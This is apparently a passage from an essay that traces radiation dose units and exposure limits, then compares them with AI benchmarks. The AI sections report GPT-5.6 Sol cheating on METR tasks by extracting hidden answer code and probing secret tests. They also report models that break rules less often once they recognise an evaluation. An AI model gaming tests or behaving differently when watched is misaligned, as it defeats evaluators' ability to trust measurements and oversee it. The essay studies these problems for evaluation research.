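Existing laws were also why the quantity measured in roentgens was given the compromise name "exposure dose" in 1956. If it had been renamed simply "exposure", a regulation that limited a worker's "dose" to so many roentgens would have referred to something that no longer officially existed.

By 1962 the ICRU thought the word "dose" no longer seemed necessary, but it did not explain what had changed. One likely reason is that new regulations, such as the American rules of 1957, set limits in rems, so regulators no longer needed to call the roentgen a unit of dose.

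### From 5 rem to 20 millisieverts

In recommendations published in 1959, the ICRP replaced the weekly limit with a lifetime limit averaging 5 rem for each year of age over 18. The table converts the main limits into yearly totals, assuming 50 working weeks.

| Year | Set by | Limit for workers | Quantity limited | Total for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | ICRP's forerunner | 1 r a week | Roentgens, in air or on the skin | 50 r |
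| 1936 | American specialists | 0.1 r a day | Roentgens in air | 28 r |
| 1954 | American committee | 0.3 rem a week | Dose to the blood-forming organs | 15 rem |
| 1959 | ICRP | 5 rem a year on average | Dose to the blood-forming organs and gonads | 5 rem |
| 1977 | ICRP | 50 mSv a year | Effective dose equivalent | 5 rem |
| 1991 | ICRP | 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years | Effective dose | 2 rem |

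All these quantities have similar values for gamma rays that irradiate the whole body evenly, so in that case the limit in the last row is roughly 25 times stricter than the limit in the first. For uneven doses, that figure can be badly wrong.

The change in 1977 is an example. The limit stayed at 5 rem a year, now written as 50 mSv, but the meaning of the number changed. Before 1977 the ICRP applied the 5 rem to the bone marrow whether or not the rest of the body received any dose. Afterwards the limit applied to the sum of all the weighted organ doses, and the marrow had a weight of 0.12. If only the marrow was irradiated, it could therefore receive

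50 mSv / 0.12 = 417 mSv

which is more than eight times as much as before. Conversely, moderate doses to several organs now counted together and could exceed the limit. The ICRP also capped the dose to any single organ at 500 mSv a year to prevent tissue reactions. The new system was more consistent about the total risk, but nobody reading only the number 5 would have known that the rule had changed.

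### How long the law took

The table compares the year of each definition with the years when American and European lawmakers adopted it. The European dates are those of directives under the Euratom treaty, which member states must then write into their own law.

| Quantity or weights | Defined | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad | 1953 | 1957 (4 years) | |
| Rem, as rad × RBE | 1953 | 1957 (4 years) | |
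| Effective dose equivalent | 1977 | 1991 (14 years) | 1980 (3 years) |
| Equivalent dose and effective dose, with the 1991 weights | 1991 | Not required | 1996 (5 years) |
| The 2007 weights | 2007 | Not required | 2013 (6 years) |

The delay for workers was longer than these figures, because employers and governments had time to comply. American employers had until January 1994 to adopt the 1991 rules, 17 years after the ICRP's recommendation. Directive 2013/59/Euratom gave member states until February 2018 to comply.

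Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had the same ICRP reports, so science alone cannot explain why the gaps differ so much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, spent the 1980s preparing its revision. When it adopted the ICRP's 1977 system in 1991, the ICRP was already replacing that system. The NRC calls effective dose the most significant technical change in the 1991 rules, because it let the commission base its limit on an estimate of cancer risk. The commission set the limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer was about the same as the risk of death in other industries.

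At the same time, the ICRP published a new limit of 20 mSv a year for workers, which the NRC declined to adopt, citing its own regulatory experience. The NRC did adopt the lower limit for the public that the ICRP had first published in 1985, but without the new quantities.

The NRC's staff tried again after the 2007 recommendations. In 2012 they asked the commissioners to approve work on a lower limit for workers, updated methods of calculating dose, and a change to gray and sievert. The commissioners approved only the updated methods. When the NRC asked for comments in 2014, it received 90 individual ones and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because the commenters doubted that the gain in safety would justify the cost. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016 after concluding that its existing rules gave adequate protection.

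Employers had a reasonable case against changing the weights, because the change does not by itself make anyone safer and requires new software, procedures and training. But with the old weights still in use in some countries, the same exposure has different official doses in different places. American rules still give neutrons of unknown energy a quality factor of 10. For the mixture of gamma rays and neutrons in the earlier comparison, an American record could therefore show 7 mSv and a European one about 12.4 mSv.

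For other exposures, the American figure is higher. A dose equivalent of 10 mSv to the gonads alone counts as 2.5 mSv under the American weight of 0.25 but 0.8 mSv under the European weight of 0.08. Anyone combining dose records from the two regions has to work from the organ doses, if they were kept.

### The limits and units now in force

The NRC limits a worker's total effective dose equivalent to 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. The European directive limits effective dose to 20 mSv a year, but national authorities may allow up to 50 mSv in a single year if the average over five years stays within 20 mSv a year.

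The gap between U.S. and European limits is wider for the lens of the eye. The NRC allows 15 rem (150 mSv) a year, while Europe, following the ICRP's lower threshold for cataract, allows 20 mSv a year or 100 mSv over five years.

European directives required member states to phase out the roentgen, the rad and the rem for public health purposes by the end of 1985. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still requires employers to keep their records in rads and rems, and in curies for the amount of a radioactive substance. It prints the gray, sievert and becquerel equivalents in brackets. The NRC's dose limits do not use the roentgen, but American product standards still do. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, limits the radiation from cabinet X-ray machines, such as baggage scanners, to 0.5 milliroentgen in an hour at 5 centimetres from the surface.

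### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its regulations to speed up the building of nuclear reactors. According to the American Institute of Physics, Trump said the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to even the smallest dose lacked a "sound scientific basis". He told the NRC to reconsider this assumption, along with the requirement based on it to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). He also told it to consider "determinate radiation limits", under which an employer would only have to show that doses were below a fixed limit, without taking further precautions.

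The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. It had rejected determinate limits for cancer because scientists do not agree that a threshold exists. It cited a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. A limit that kept every worker below such a threshold would have to be at least five times stricter than the present one, which is not what the order's supporters wanted.

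The NRC would therefore keep the straight-line model. In announcing the proposal, the NRC (2026) said that it would maintain the existing dose limits for workers and the public. It also left the limit for the eye at 15 rem a year, although the NCRP recommended 5 rem in 2016. The NRC called the new evidence on cataract preliminary and pointed out that its yearly limit is less than half the ICRP's threshold of 50 rad. The second argument is weak because the ICRP applies that threshold to the total dose, even when a worker receives it over many years. Someone who received 15 rem of gamma rays in the eye every year would pass 50 rad in the fourth year.

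The proposal would change how strictly the limits apply. Some workers could exceed an annual limit if they stayed within a limit covering several years and their employer took certain steps. A company could apply for higher limits for members of the public, with suitable controls. The proposal would also replace the ALARA requirement with a "graded approach", in which an employer must take more precautions as doses approach the limit. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

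Critics object mainly to this last change. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues that the rule would greatly weaken protection even though the NRC has confirmed the science behind the existing system. Most workers receive far less than 5 rem a year, so the rules for doses below the limit matter more to them than the limit itself. The NRC replies that employers had come to treat ALARA as a duty to make every possible reduction, however small, and that they could keep their present programmes.

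The proposal's only change to the quantities would be to let employers use newer methods of calculating dose, including those based on the 2007 recommendations, without applying for an exemption. The NRC's rules would then allow general use of the 2007 weights for the first time, 19 years after the ICRP published them. Two American companies could report different doses for the same exposure and compare both with the same 5 rem limit. A company whose workers are exposed to neutrons would have little reason to switch, because the newer weight for neutrons would raise their recorded doses.

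None of this is law yet. The order gave the NRC 18 months, and in March 2026 officials said they were on course to finish by 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). Public comments on the radiation rule closed on 31 August. A September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 17 February 2027 for the final version, almost three months after the deadline.

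## What the change in radiation units suggests about AI benchmarks

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem that radiation regulators had in the 1950s. They want to prevent harm, but the figures available to them describe something easier to measure. Many of these figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark gives several hundred questions or programming problems to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and computer code to produce both. The score is the percentage that the model solves.

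A regulator wants to know how likely a system is to cause or assist some harm, and how large the harm would be. A score of 80 per cent on a programming test does not directly measure either. It may still be useful, as the roentgen was, if it rises and falls with the danger.

The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a centre that works on AI. According to NIST, many people who evaluate AI systems do not say precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, notes that people have only recently applied the science of measurement to AI risk assessment.

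*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using the history of measurement as a guide. It draws on physics, which has standard metres and kilograms, and psychology, which has methods for scoring traits that nobody can observe directly. Comparisons between AI benchmarks and radiation dosimetry are hard to find, so the parallel is an analogy that needs testing on actual cases.

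### Construct validity

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or reading ability. A score has construct validity if it tracks that attribute. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to AI, where the constructs include "safety" and "robustness". Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in the definitions, the tasks and the scoring.

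*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a study in which only 16 per cent of the benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever data was convenient to collect. The survey also separates several kinds of evidence for validity, including whether the tasks cover the whole subject and whether the score agrees with other measures of the same thing and differs from measures of other things. A regulator will care most about whether the score predicts how a system behaves once people are using it.

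The roentgen would have passed some of these checks and failed others. It tracked absorbed dose well in muscle but badly in bone, so the close agreement between the best free-air chambers did not help a doctor who wanted to know the dose to a patient's bones. Similarly, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what its designers meant it to measure.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

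The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers wanted to cover models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There was no agreed scale for measuring capability, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

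A developer can estimate this number before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, the count is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

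6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just under the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over. An outsider can make a rough check from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that rate, they reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

Training compute, like exposure, is a convenient measure that describes what goes in instead of what results. But the factor that converts exposure to absorbed dose, for a given photon energy and tissue, is the same today as in 1928, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

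If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a new model with that capability would fall below the threshold. The count also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer a question, although many recent models perform better when they spend longer on an answer.

The Act allows for some of this. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. The Commission can also move the threshold. This resembles the American committee's two rules of 1954, under which a reading in air could stand in for a dose inside the body that few employers could measure.

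The resemblance extends to differences between jurisdictions. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the Californian definition, while its developer has extra duties in Europe. A threshold like this is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, since it is easy to apply, even before anyone has used the model. It would be a poor measure of how dangerous one model is compared with another, and lawmakers have not used it as one.

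### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

Developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. The usual tests consist of questions about laboratory methods and knowledge, many written by experts, and the leading models outscore experts on several of these tests. The scores are a proxy for how much further a novice would get in a laboratory with a model's help.

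Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly measured how access to language models affects novices' laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

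The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models managed it (5.2 per cent), and so did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 0.79

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal, so the result does not show that the models made people worse. It also cannot rule out that they doubled the chance of success. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent when they chose the size of the trial. With the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

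Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing human cells, 69 per cent of the group with language models succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. The group with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that help from a language model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

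This ratio works much like relative biological effectiveness and also depends on the conditions. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often cannot. A benchmark of questions in technical language may therefore predict how much a model helps a trained biologist but overstate how much it helps a beginner. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

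*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, changes the explanation, drawing on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen correctly, because the right pieces were among those they had ordered. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle.

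The notebooks showed that many people had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who ordered anything, 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate at the bench could be as high as 12 in 29 (41 per cent) rather than 12 in 56 (21 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice at this stage. The higher figure may overstate the participants' skill, since those who chose correctly may also have had steadier hands, but it weakens the claim that text cannot teach laboratory work.

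Choosing DNA pieces from a list needs no laboratory, so a benchmark could have tested it. Part of the gap between the question tests and the trial therefore arose because the tests covered the wrong things, which is easier to fix than a lack of hands-on skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because tests with images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of real results. The benchmark is closer to laboratory work but still doesn't involve novices.

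The trial is also dated. It ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that new trials could find a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### A time horizon with three values

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes what may be the best-known chart of AI progress, with a vertical axis in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert ten hours, but the horizon does not measure how long the model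 itself works.

To find the horizon, METR has people complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *b* is 1 and *h* is ten hours, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks of two and a half hours.

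In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model broke the test rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid a program in an intermediate submission to find out about the secret tests. METR calls this cheating, and its estimate of the horizon depended on how it scored those attempts.

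| Scoring of attempts that broke the rules | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | What the number would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Ability to finish tasks within the rules |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the attempts that kept to the rules |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Ability to get a passing mark by any means |

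A model's success rate can depend on how the scorer treats rule-breaking. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It solves the task properly in three, breaks the rules in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if rule-breaking counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the scorer discards those four attempts.

The highest time-horizon estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier chart showed horizons doubling every four months. A factor of 24 is about four and a half doublings, so at that rate the choice of scoring rule changed the result by as much as a year and a half of progress. By comparison, the old disagreement over the size of the rep was 12 per cent.

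The hour is an agreed unit, but the quantity that METR expresses in hours remains unsettled, much as the ICRU concluded about the roentgen in 1962. Each of the three definitions could interest a regulator. An employer who wants reliable software cares about work done within the rules. Someone who worries about a system escaping human control may care more about what it can achieve by any means, and would also want to know how often it breaks the rules. METR published all three values and called none of them robust. It judged the model's abilities from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

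Even without rule-breaking, the horizon changes with choices that have nothing to do with the model. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and its estimates for existing models changed, though generally within their margins of error. That March, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 per cent of the set, lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, by 40 per cent. It also estimated that correcting errors in the human times could cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

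Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study no model succeeded in more than 30 per cent of attempts on the messier half of the tasks, which METR itself considered closer to real work. That figure is out of date because it comes from earlier models, but critics still raise the objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts drawn from such charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that the real research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than the charts imply, and that the gap is widening. His data come from the companies themselves, so outsiders can check them only to a limited extent.

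METR has begun to measure other things. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and open-ended ones that need judgement. For one task, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, it directly examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating AI research at the company. METR (2026) noted that it did not intend this work to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The question is closer to what regulators want to know, but no one can answer it by counting correct answers.

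### A coding test that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code before the fix, then writes a repair. Automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version. Developers of leading models then quoted their scores as a standard measure of ability, and OpenAI used such tests to track capabilities under its safety policy.

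By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in half a year, to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

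They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required a detail that the description did not mention. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", so any repair that gave the function a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining seven had other faults.

These 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. The benchmark therefore had almost no room left to measure improvement near the top of its scale. The roentgen had a similar upper limit, at about 3 MeV.

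A second fault raised scores. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the description, for at least some problems. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the industry had gained in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

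OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. An automated review found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249. The Decoder adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models had copied answers from the projects' records of past changes.

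The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, reaching about 587 tasks. By the automated count, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs, while others have tests that reject correct work. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total, but nobody can tell from the score how much.

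Physicists also found faults in their instruments, but they could calculate the error or remove it through better design, and it did not grow as people used the chamber. Benchmark contamination gets worse with use, because people discuss well-known benchmarks and those discussions end up in the next model's training data.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The rad worked because energy is a conserved physical quantity. A laboratory can measure it in several independent ways, and when the results disagree, physicists know that at least one is wrong. Two benchmarks of "reasoning" can disagree without either being wrong, since they may measure different abilities. This difference is serious, but psychologists have no conserved quantity for reading ability either, and they still measure it usefully. Their methods may be a better guide for AI than the gray, which is partly why *Towards Measurement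 Theory for Artificial Intelligence* draws on both physics and psychology.

Radiation scientists could also count harm in people, mainly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No comparable record links AI systems to harm, and nobody should want one for a rare catastrophe. Trials such as Hong and colleagues' can fill part of the gap, as experiments on mice once did for neutrons, but they are expensive. If the success rate without language models were the same as in their trial, a new trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times the size of theirs, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared.

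Harm from misuse also depends on who uses a system and who is defending against them, so it can change while the system's benchmark score stays the same. Suppose 200 people a year attempt some crime and 5 per cent have the skill to carry it out. If defenders stop half of these, five crimes succeed. A language model that raises the skilled share to 7 per cent, the ratio of 1.4 from the laboratory trial, raises the number to seven. If the model also encourages twice as many people to try, the number is 14. If defenders then learn to stop three-quarters, it falls back to seven.

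Radiation risk also varies between people, but the differences change slowly, and a thyroid's sensitivity does not change in response to a dose limit. By contrast, criminals and defenders both change their methods.

The deepest difference between measuring radiation and testing AI is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas an X-ray beam does not react to being measured. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of secret rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised a test, and the researchers found that this recognition made rule-breaking less frequent. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in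 ordinary use.

METR saw related behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning referred to the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the rule-breaking was obvious enough to catch. If a later model showed much less rule-breaking, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. Unlike a low reading from a free-air chamber, a low rate of detected rule-breaking could then mean either that the model was safe or that its fault was well hidden.

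Independence is a more practical difference. When physicists compared national X-ray standards, no manufacturer of X-ray tubes could veto the result. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published summary. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also cautions against treating the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days and tested it on five tasks.

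### How good a proxy has to be

The history of radiation supports the view that a crude measure is good enough for precaution. Limits in roentgens protected X-ray workers for two decades before the rad existed. Waiting for a perfect measure leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and the usual way to compensate for a crude one is a wide margin of safety. *The Singapore Consensus* similarly argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large margins.

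However, a margin helps only if we know in which direction the measure errs. The ICRU designed the quantities that badges measure so that they would err on the high side. Coding benchmark scores can err in either direction, because faulty tests lower them and contamination raises them. The error in training compute is more predictable among models of the same generation, but as methods improve, a compute threshold becomes more likely to miss dangerous models. It is therefore a sound precaution only if somebody keeps updating it.

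People who put validity first would reply that a number with an unclear meaning can do more damage than no number, because officials will rely on it. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against using benchmark results alone as assurance for policy decisions, and a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nine systemic problems in benchmarking. OpenAI itself acknowledges that faulty tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Its two audits are good evidence for this view, since a widely trusted replacement was about as faulty as the test it replaced.

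However, the demand is too strong as a condition for acting at all. The ICRU adopted the rad before it had published the tables people needed to use it, and it accepted dose equivalent in 1962 with theoretical questions still open. Companies that dislike regulation could also use the demand to put off testing indefinitely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, acknowledges that critics of safety evaluation could exploit its findings, and states that its purpose is to strengthen evaluation. It would be more reasonable to require that each benchmark come with a statement of what it measures and the range over which it works, as the roentgen eventually did.

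The remaining question is whether to combine several tests into one weighted score, as effective dose combines organ doses. HELM Safety already averages five benchmarks into a single score, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that construct validity is easier to examine in a single component, which might measure one thing. But even a component that targets the right attribute can fail to distinguish between the models being compared.

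When models have different strengths, the choice of weights can change which one ranks first. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on a test of refusing dangerous requests and 0.5 on a test of resisting manipulation, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, A leads by 0.70 to 0.65. If the second test counts for 70 per cent, B leads by 0.67 to 0.62. The ICRP could use cancer figures to argue about the weights for radiation. For these two tests, nobody knows how much harm corresponds to a point on either scale, so whoever chooses the weights decides which model ranks first without comparable evidence.

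Supporters of a combined score can fairly argue that refusing to set weights does not remove them. A regulator who makes one decision from ten results has weighted them, and a published formula at least lets others object. The American committee likewise set its factor of 10 for fast neutrons with little human evidence. But it had evidence of measurable injuries in animals, and all its doses were in the same unit of absorbed energy before it multiplied them. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that any description of risk depends on the circumstances in which it was produced. An official AI risk score today would mostly record its committee's opinions, and reporting it to two decimal places would hide that. Publishing the separate results, with the reasons for each decision, would be less tidy but would let others see the judgement involved.
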